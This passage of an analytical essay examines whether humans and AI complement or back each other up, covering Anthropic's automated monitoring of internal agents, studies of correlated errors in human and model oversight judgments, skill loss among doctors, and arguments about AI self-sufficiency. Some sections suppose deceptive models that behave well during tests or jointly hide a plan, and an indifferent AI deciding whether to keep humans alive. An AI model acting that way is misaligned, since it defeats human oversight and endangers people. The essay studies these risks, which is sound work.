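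The estimate comes from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI's work. The supervision figures don't depend on such evaluations. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked one decision in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review. People were still supervising, but they saw only about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged.

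Mint explains that a fully autonomous AI system would find a problem, decide what work it needed, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without any human involvement. Claude had not reached that level in any area that Anthropic measured, so people were still doing some of this work in each one. The estimate doesn't show whether they did it because Claude couldn't or because Anthropic wanted a person involved.

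### The roles people keep

Choosing a problem involves deciding what is worth doing and guessing which approach will work. Guessing well is a skill, and Alpöge's guess was excellent. Chess players once had a similar advantage in choosing openings and deciding which engine to trust, but they lost it. What is worth doing, however, depends on what people want. An AI system could learn to predict their wishes very well, but people can still insist on making the decision themselves, unless they hand it over to save time.

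People and machines already divide the work of judging results in this way. Machines check whether a proof is valid, and they do it better than people. People still check whether it proves what they intended, and at Anthropic they review the most serious cases that the monitors flag. People may still be better at this, but they also have a reason to keep doing it themselves, because a machine that misunderstood what they wanted could repeat the mistake when it checked its own work. These checks don't settle whether a result is worth having. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes Tao's hope that his profession will give less credit for proving things first and more for explaining them, refereeing them and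 finding the right proof.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. On that definition, mathematics will always need people to understand it, though an AI system might eventually explain the Riemann proof better than any professor.

Humans remain responsible for the work mainly because people insist on it. The researchers who worked with Aletheia wrote the final versions of all their papers themselves, including one whose mathematics came entirely from the AI. They reasoned that whoever signs a paper answers for everything in it, and that only a human can do that. But a human signature protects others only if the signer can tell when to refuse. Alpöge could safely sign a proof although he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, because Lean had checked them. A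 doctor who approved treatments she did not understand would have no such check.

Of these roles, the safest from competition is the one in which people want a human for their own sake, because a better machine is no substitute. In November 2026 Chess Mail was following the world championship match between Sindarov and Gukesh, although either man would lose badly to a free program. FIDE (2025), the international chess federation, reported larger prize funds for several events. Even correspondence chess still attracts players, and entries for the first stage of its world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, despite the many draws in the final. This kind of demand protects chess players' income, but it gives them no say over how engines develop.

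### How far chess is a guide

In *Gwern about centaurs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern predicts that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. Another commenter replies that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and complete information. Gwern answers that enthusiasts for partnership were happy to generalise from chess while it suited them. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the generalisation sounder. Correspondence chess players also seem to have helped their engines for longer than ten years.

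Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so engines can play millions of games against themselves and learn from every result. Mathematicians can now use Lean to check proofs automatically, and programmers can run much of their code to see if it works. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Feedback in medicine is slower and less certain, because a treatment may take years to show its effects and patients disagree about which risks are worth taking. Human partners could last much longer there than in chess. They may not last as long in AI research. Losing them there would matter most for human control, because faster AI research could shorten the partnership in every other field.

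Law and taste can also keep people in a role after their skill is no longer needed. Chess federations ban engines from human tournaments, which does almost no harm because nobody needs the strongest possible chess. If a hospital kept a doctor in charge who was less accurate than an AI, more patients would die, so a law protecting the doctor's job would be much harder to defend.

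## Do humans and AI make different mistakes?

In chess, human partners were useful as long as they could spot some of the engine's mistakes. People who want humans to supervise AI in hospitals, laboratories and governments are counting on the same ability. Recent experiments show that people and AI models get partly different questions wrong, and that a model's errors are less similar to people's than to another model's. But nobody has yet found a reliable way to use this difference to make better decisions, and people's mistakes become more like a model's when they use its help.

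### Why different mistakes help

If two judges are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The table uses p = 0.35, which is roughly how often people and AI each erred in the largest experiment on this question.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.41 | 22% | 78% |
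| 0.60 | 26% | 74% |
| 1 | 35% | 65% |

The last column is what the pair would achieve if somebody always picked the right answer.

Being different is not useful by itself. For example, the errors from flipping a coin are unrelated to any doctor's, but coin flips would add nothing to a panel of doctors. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on human groups, in which people who approach a problem in different ways can outperform people who are individually stronger but think alike. However, a group can also become so varied that its members no longer work well together.

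### People and models on the same questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions that someone checking an AI system might face, such as whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They compared answers from 416 people recruited online with answers from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people and the most common of five answers from each model.

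People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8%, only the people on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have scored 78.0%, 12.7 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. The figures for Gemini were similar.

On the questions held back for testing, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. People were slightly less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. A less accurate judge can therefore be the better partner for a model if it makes different mistakes.

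Some of the differences followed a pattern. In one group of household tasks, people refused 48 dangerous instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising harmless instructions, correctly accepting 15 that people refused. In reports from an AI trading agent, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest messages as deceptive that people had cleared, but it caught four deceptive ones that people missed.

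These results probably overstate how much people can add in general. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they kept only those on which a trial model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a set of questions because AI had already nearly mastered it. On one test of finding hidden backdoors in computer code, the trial model scored 95.8%. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also available when the researchers collected their data in July and August 2026. However, the people were not experts, and specialists might have caught more.

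### Help that spreads the machine's errors

One way to combine people with AI is to let the AI advise them. Shi and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, without indicating which it favoured. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the person to answer the rest and review the result.

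| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions (Sonnet helping) | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Error correlation with Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on all questions (Gemini helping) | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Error correlation with Gemini | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The correlations follow from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for the full set of questions. When people had help, their errors matched each model's at least as closely as the two models' errors matched each other, so a second AI model would have been as good a check as the people were.

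In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot how common eating disorders were in their demographic group. The chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged this without help recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet's list of answers included the correct one, but two of the three people who saw the list chose a wrong one.

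On the deception questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but its list also included the right one, only 11% of people who picked from the list chose correctly. Gemini often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

The people with and without help took part in separate studies, and there is no record that the researchers assigned them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. But with two quite different kinds of help, people got better at agreeing with the model when it was right and worse at catching it when it was wrong. This is worrying for oversight because supervisors are there to catch the model's mistakes. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have seen a small improvement with Gemini and might have concluded that its supervisors were doing a better job.

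Other kinds of help might do less damage. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jain and others in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Both ideas still need testing on the hardest cases, where the model is confident but wrong.

### Knowing whom to believe

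Another way to combine people with AI is to let people answer on their own and use a rule to choose between their answers and the model's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they scored each combination by whichever rule turned out to work best, the average result was 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

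Most of the rules relied on confidence, which is a poor guide. Given one of its right answers and one of its wrong ones, Sonnet expressed more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement among the three people was an even weaker signal, at 64%. On 39 dangerous robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule that picked the more consistent source chose Sonnet's answer. Some rules helped a little. Over all the test questions, choosing the more consistent source raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, but perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1%.

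This failure is consistent with a larger body of evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

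Combining people and AI beat either alone where people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at choosing between options, though the gain in creative tasks (g = 0.19) could be due to chance.

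Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find 420 papers and extract the results. People working with AI again did better than people alone, with a gain of 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, with a loss of 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but this might reflect the kinds of task that are easy to divide.

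People may also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the studies behind the 2024 result and finds that most gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when people found out afterwards whether they had been right. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. Doctors often learn eventually whether a diagnosis was correct, but people supervising AI to prevent a catastrophe would get very little such feedback, and none after a catastrophe from which nobody recovered.

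### Fewer errors, more false alarms

As AI improves, it leaves fewer errors for people to catch. In Shi and colleagues' data, people without help corrected 37% of Sonnet's wrong answers and disagreed with 24% of its right ones. If the same rates applied to an AI system that was right 99% of the time, it would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and people would catch 37 of them. They would also object to about 2,350 correct decisions, or 64 false alarms for every mistake they caught.

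A hospital could not accept 64 needless delays for each useful correction when prescribing antibiotics, because the delays would harm more patients than the corrections saved. For launching a weapon or releasing an engineered virus, that many delays would be well worth accepting to prevent one disaster. It may therefore still be worth consulting people about rare, irreversible decisions long after they have stopped improving the average decision. This depends on whether they can still recognise the mistakes that better AI makes, which may be the subtlest ones.

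### How alike AI models are

If people are an imperfect check on AI, a supervisor might prefer to ask several models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

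Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some agreement is appropriate, since good judges would all reject an unqualified applicant, but a qualified applicant whom the models all underrated would also have received no interviews.

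Newer models show the same thing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.56. To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many unrelated judges a panel is worth:

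effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the three models are worth 1.4 independent judges.

The errors of leading models and small, freely available ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the small models added variety mainly by being wrong about a third of the time, and GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves scored 93.3%.

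Correlations between pairs of judges can also hide the risk that all the judges will fail at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are unrelated. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. Or all three might be right on a quarter, with exactly two wrong on each of the rest. If the remaining errors are split equally among the judges, the correlation between each pair is the same in both cases, but all three fail together only in the first. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that real models are closer to the first case. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

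Having models vote does little to solve the problem. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the models that got it right.

### What a crowd of people adds

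In forecasting, human crowds have an advantage over groups of AI models because people's errors are less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. These figures measure how far each forecast missed, so they are not directly comparable with the correlations for right and wrong answers. By the effective-number formula, a thousand people with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent forecasters, while a thousand models at 0.77 are equivalent to 1.3.

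In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (September 2026), Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues asked 73 researchers and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, make it more or less likely to discuss racial or gender inequality, and then to propose a theory to explain why. A score of 1 meant that the predictions matched the data perfectly, and 0 was no better than chance.

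| Prediction | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

The average model was at least as good as the average person, but pooling predictions helped people more in every row. People's predictions were 86% more diverse than the models', so more of their errors cancelled out. The difference between the two pooled scores is clearly larger than chance would produce only in the first row. For pairs of features in the gender task, both groups did little better than guessing. In the last row, the models stayed ahead after pooling because they were much better individually. Variety can make up for a small gap in ability, but perhaps not a large one.

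People and models also made some of the same mistakes. The share of women among the authors was one of the best predictors of whether a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. Most people and models apparently treated facts about gender as relevant only to papers about gender. Adding AI to a human panel, or people to an AI panel, would not have corrected that mistake.

The models' theories were longer and more elaborate, and expert raters who did not know the source of each theory preferred them. But more elaborate theories were not associated with more accurate predictions. A research director who could hire only one adviser might reasonably choose a model, but if every director did so, science would lose the variety that made the human crowd wise.

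### Does using AI make people think alike?

Many people now consult the same few models, so AI could help each person while making the group less varied. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) describes a study in which AI suggestions made individual writers' stories more creative but also more similar. In another, suggestions from a Western language model moved Indian authors towards a Western style. These studies show that AI can make people's writing more alike while they are using it, but not that the same people would go on to reason alike without it, and the long-term effect is still unknown.

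Convergence can also be harmless. When Li and colleagues showed the researchers the real data, the researchers' theories became about 12% less spread out, as one would expect of people who have learned the same facts. Convergence is harmful when people make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of that, because it measured whether people could still answer correctly when the model was wrong. But it too tested people only while they had the model's help.

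According to Hemmatian and colleagues, when members of a group see one another's answers before giving their own, their opinions become more similar, the group's error grows, and people become overconfident. Connected groups usually reach agreement, but they tend to agree on the truth only if no small set of members has too much influence. A model that hundreds of millions of people consult has more influence than any member of an ordinary group. If its advice raised the correlation between a thousand people's errors from 0.1 to 0.3, their average judgment would be about as accurate as that of three independent judges instead of ten.

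Shared mistakes matter most for AI risk when they are about AI itself. If people judge whether a model is trustworthy by asking that model, or others like it, then agreement between the people and the models is weak evidence that the model is trustworthy.

### Could AI supply the variety itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, expect human variety to lose its value. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would benefit from diverse advice. But they argue that it could get better advice by designing AI minds that would be far more diverse than humans and use much less energy.

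They are probably right that this is possible. All humans have the same basic kind of brain, and there is no reason to think they have found every useful way of thinking. The similarity of today's models is weak evidence against them, because companies train those models on much of the same text and judge them by many of the same tests. Engineers can make AI think differently from people when they try to. Sourati and Evans's program, for example, could search for ideas far from those scientists would think of, although the ideas became worthless if it went too far.

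The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence would keep humans around for their opinions. Even if human judgement added something, a few thousand people might supply all of it. But Yudkowsky and Soares are asking what an AI system would need. People deciding whether that system is safe need a check that will not fail when the system does, and minds that the system designed for itself might not provide one.

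Anyone who designs a set of varied minds has to decide which ones work. Suppose an AI system creates a thousand very different advisers, tests them on sample problems and keeps the hundred that score best. If the scoring wrongly rates a dangerous plan as good, those hundred will tend to approve of that plan, however differently they reason.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar problems in software that AI models write, defend and test. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, sometimes descend from the same earlier model, and are evaluated on the same standard tests. They also check their work against the same specification, which they did not write and cannot question. The paper cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which combining models reduced shared failures but improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors had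 been unrelated.

Diversity among AI models would be more convincing if separate organisations, with reasons to expose each other's failures, trained the models on different data and selected them using different tests. Somebody would then have to measure how often all the models failed together, using new questions with known answers, and repeat the measurement whenever a model changed. The models would also need separate data centres and power supplies, because models that make different mistakes can still lose power at the same time.

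To be 95% confident that a group of models fails together less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a joint failure. Testers can collect that many mathematics problems, but they can't do the same for plans that will shape the next century, because nobody knows the right answers. Human judges have the same difficulty, except when the question is what people want. Human judgement then partly determines the right answer, though people can still be mistaken about what would satisfy them.

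Judges can also fail together on purpose. Two models might make completely different arithmetic errors and still both hide a plan that would benefit them both. Accuracy tests could miss this, because a deceptive model would have good reason to behave well during the test. People can be bribed, threatened or fooled, but most would have a strong reason to speak up about a plan that endangered humanity. AIs could become far more varied than humans and still not provide this safeguard, unless people had some other way to know what the models were trying to achieve.

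## Could humans or machines carry on if the other failed?

A radiologist who can spot a program's mistakes may still be unable to run her department if the program stops working. She complements the program by catching its mistakes, but redundancy requires that one can do the job when the other fails. Complementarity can undermine redundancy, because people and machines that each concentrate on what they do best lose the ability to do the rest.

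### What a backup is worth

Suppose people and machines each have a 10% chance of failing in a given decade, and their failures are independent. If either could keep civilisation going alone, civilisation would collapse only if both failed, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If civilisation needed both, it would collapse if either failed, and the chance of that is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%. Needing both therefore makes collapse 19 times as likely, even though the chance of each failing is the same.

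A common-cause failure removes much of the benefit of a backup. Suppose one event that would disable both sides has a probability of 0.02, a fifth of each side's total risk, and each side also fails for its own reasons with a probability of 0.08. Even with a backup, civilisation now collapses with a probability of about 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.026, and the shared event accounts for three-quarters of that.

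| Arrangement | Collapse within a decade | Collapse within a century |
|---|---|---|
| Either side can carry on alone, independent failures | 1% | 10% |
| Either side can carry on alone, a fifth of the risk shared | 2.6% | 23% |
| Civilisation needs both, independent failures | 19% | 88% |

The last column assumes that survivors repair whatever has failed before the next decade begins. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. They also describe the survival of civilisation rather than of people, so machines carrying on after all humans had died would count as a success in the first row.

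In Restrepo's model, output hardly falls when people stop working. This weakens their bargaining power, but it also makes the economy more reliable, because machines can cover for them. Where human work is essential, an epidemic that kept workers at home would do as much damage as a strike, and it couldn't be ended by negotiation.

### Applying the arithmetic to each view

Complementarity is riskiest when neither side has a fallback, as on the island where software controls the power and a small crew repairs the software's hardware. Licklider's scientist was much safer, because losing the computer would only have slowed the work. A fallback doesn't have to be as good as what it replaces. A hospital that can treat half its usual patients without software can keep treating them while it gets the software working again.

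Under replacement, people might forget how to run anything, leaving civilisation entirely dependent on AI. With a single AI system, the risk in the example would be 0.1. Extra copies would help only up to a point, as with the hospital's identical pumps. If a fifth of that risk came from faults common to every copy, the chance of losing them all would never fall below 0.02. People who relied on the AI for food and water could die when it stopped, even if the original fault was harmless to humans.

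Merger could make a failure easier or harder to survive. A doctor with an implant has a backup if her brain works normally without it, but if she has moved half her memory into the implant, she needs both parts. A fault could also spread from one part to the other through the connection. If every fault reached both, having two parts would give no protection, and the risk would be 0.1 instead of 0.01. Emulated people would be safe from biological viruses, but they would run on computers, so anything that destroyed the world's computers would stop both them and the AI.

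### Threats to people and threats to machines

People and computers cannot catch each other's viruses, which is a good reason to want a civilisation that includes both. But this difference gives less protection than it seems to, because each side depends on the other.

A pandemic harms people first, and machines then begin to fail because power stations, data centres and chip factories lose staff. A severe solar storm affects machines first. It disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can damage the large transformers connected to them. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. If a stronger one destroyed many transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, people would be physically unhurt but might lose clean water, refrigeration and hospital care.

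Cyberattacks could spread faster than any solar damage could be repaired. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines. It then runs those models on the victims' processors to work out how to infect more machines.

| Threat | What it strikes first | How the damage spreads | Who could restore the loss today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | People | Machines lose their operators and repairers | Surviving people |
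| Severe solar storm | Power grids | Water, food and medical services stop | People, once they had new transformers |
| Cyberattack | Computers | Hospitals, payments and deliveries stop | People with clean copies of the software |
| Loss of chip factories | The supply of new computers | AI services shrink as old chips wear out | People, over years or decades |

People appear in every row of the last column because machines cannot yet do any of these repairs from start to finish. Few people used chatbots before late 2022, and most of the people who ran farms, hospitals and power stations then are still working. They could manage without AI today, but it would be much harder without electricity or ordinary computers.

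AI could not manage without people. In a January 2026 post, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what a self-sufficient AI population would need to keep copying itself after every human had died. It would have to maintain power stations and data centres with robots, mine very pure quartz, turn it into chips and protect itself against hazards such as solar storms. She guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people.

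*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years.

Part of their disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because they would have lost what thousands of specialists knew about the settings and faults of particular machines. That loss would make it hard for people to restore AI, and harder still for AI to carry on alone. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently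 capable AI could rediscover it by trial and error. But it would have to do so before its existing chips wore out.

They also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mainly software, which is improving quickly. Lee points to robots' hands, their running costs and how often they break down. Six years before the debate, he reported on small delivery robots that seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

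Lee expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, while people carry parts to them and fix breakdowns. Even if such an economy were very rich, it could stop if those people fell ill. They would also be scattered, because sites such as a mine in Chile need workers on site. A pandemic that spared billions of people could still leave a crucial factory without the few who knew how to keep it open.

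People could be essential to machines and still be unable to take over if the machines failed. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Those people could repair the AI's power supply by following its instructions. If the AI failed, the instructions would stop, and the workers might not know which valve to close.

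### Would an AI keep people as repairers?

Some writers hope that even an AI that did not care about people would keep them alive in case it needed repairs. A. Nobody argues in an essay that a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable both computers and robots while leaving people able to improvise. A commenter in the discussion *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments* remembers hearing a similar idea from Vernor Vinge, that people would rebuild the machines if they all disappeared, so keeping people would be "a kind of backup system". People have at least built a technological civilisation once, which no machine has done.

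*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses the argument to the AI itself and adds that extermination is irreversible. An AI that spares people can still kill them later, and it will still have them if it discovers a use for them. Turchin thinks an AI could look after humanity with a millionth of its resources.

A. Nobody admits that an AI could almost certainly design better backups than people, which seriously weakens the argument. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of suffering a disaster it can't recover from alone, and people would repair it half the time. Keeping them lowers its risk of permanent failure by 5 percentage points, which outweighs a 1-point risk that they would rebel and shut it down. If the AI also had shielded robots that could repair it after 95% of disasters, people would lower its risk by only 0.25 points. It would then be safer without them, unless competition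 among AI systems favoured those that people could restore.

People would be more useful to the AI if its robots shared a weakness with the machines they were supposed to repair. The AI might not know about such a weakness in advance, which is a reason to keep people as a backup that works very differently from its machines. But it would not need eight billion people for that. A critic in *An appeal to AI superintelligence reasons not to preserve* accepts that there are valid reasons to keep some humans, but says they don't require anything near the present population.

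In an essay, A. Nobody imagines a small group of caretakers whose numbers the AI controls and whom it raises to fear life without it. A. Nobody recognises that this might defeat its own purpose, because people the AI had trained never to act independently could be useless in an emergency. A reader's reply in *Living with AGI how to avoid extinction* suggests keeping several separate groups with different degrees of freedom, so that one group's failure would not remove the whole backup. Even that would be a dismal way to escape extinction, and if the caretakers could never regain control of their future, it would still be an existential catastrophe.

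### Do people keep the skills they would need?

People are a backup only while they can do the work. In the earlier example, suppose machines run everything, and people who are still able to act succeed in taking over a fraction r of the time. The probability of collapse is then

0.1 × (1 − 0.9r)

The probability of collapse is 0.01 if people always succeed and 0.055 if they succeed half the time, so losing half their ability makes collapse more than five times as likely.

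Medicine offers some evidence about how quickly that ability declines. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations during the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

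The two periods had different patients, and the researchers could not adjust for every difference. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. But the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect the rate. The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors might have missed more because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

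In an earlier study that fits that suggestion, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI assistance, perhaps because they were waiting for the program to mark something. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but that would not help the first patients the doctors examined after the AI failed. The harm to patients may also have been smaller than the headline figure implies, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

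A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

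| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear difference between either group's results before and after using AI. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and what they were still learning on the job could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

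Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Polish study is more relevant to judging a fallback, because a sudden failure would affect people who had been using AI the day before. The Norwegian result gives some hope that they would recover.

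*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. In a matched sample of 4,712 patients over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Practising without AI might have preserved the doctors' skills, but the Polish doctors also did almost half of their later examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single study. That seems right. The evidence makes skill loss a reasonable worry but doesn't show how large it is or how long it lasts.

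Airlines have relied on automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. If this is true of other jobs, people may keep the physical skills they need in an emergency but lose the judgement of when and how to use them.

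Air France Flight 447 shows how one fault can disable a machine and mislead its human backup. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's three speed sensors, all of the same design, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over with unreliable speed readings. They raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and they never recovered. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

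Doctors and hospitals can have understandable reasons to accept some loss of skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If a hospital gained those 8 percentage points whenever the AI worked and lost the Polish study's 6 points whenever it didn't, AI would improve the average result unless it was unavailable more than 57% of the time. An administrator who looked only at averages would have no reason to preserve doctors' ability to work without AI. For civilisation, though, one irreparable failure would matter more than decades of better averages.

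### Why weak links may bring the risks first

Jones, whose model explains why a few hard tasks could delay rapid growth, argues that the same weak links may speed up AI's risks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the most fragile part of a complicated process limits the whole. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

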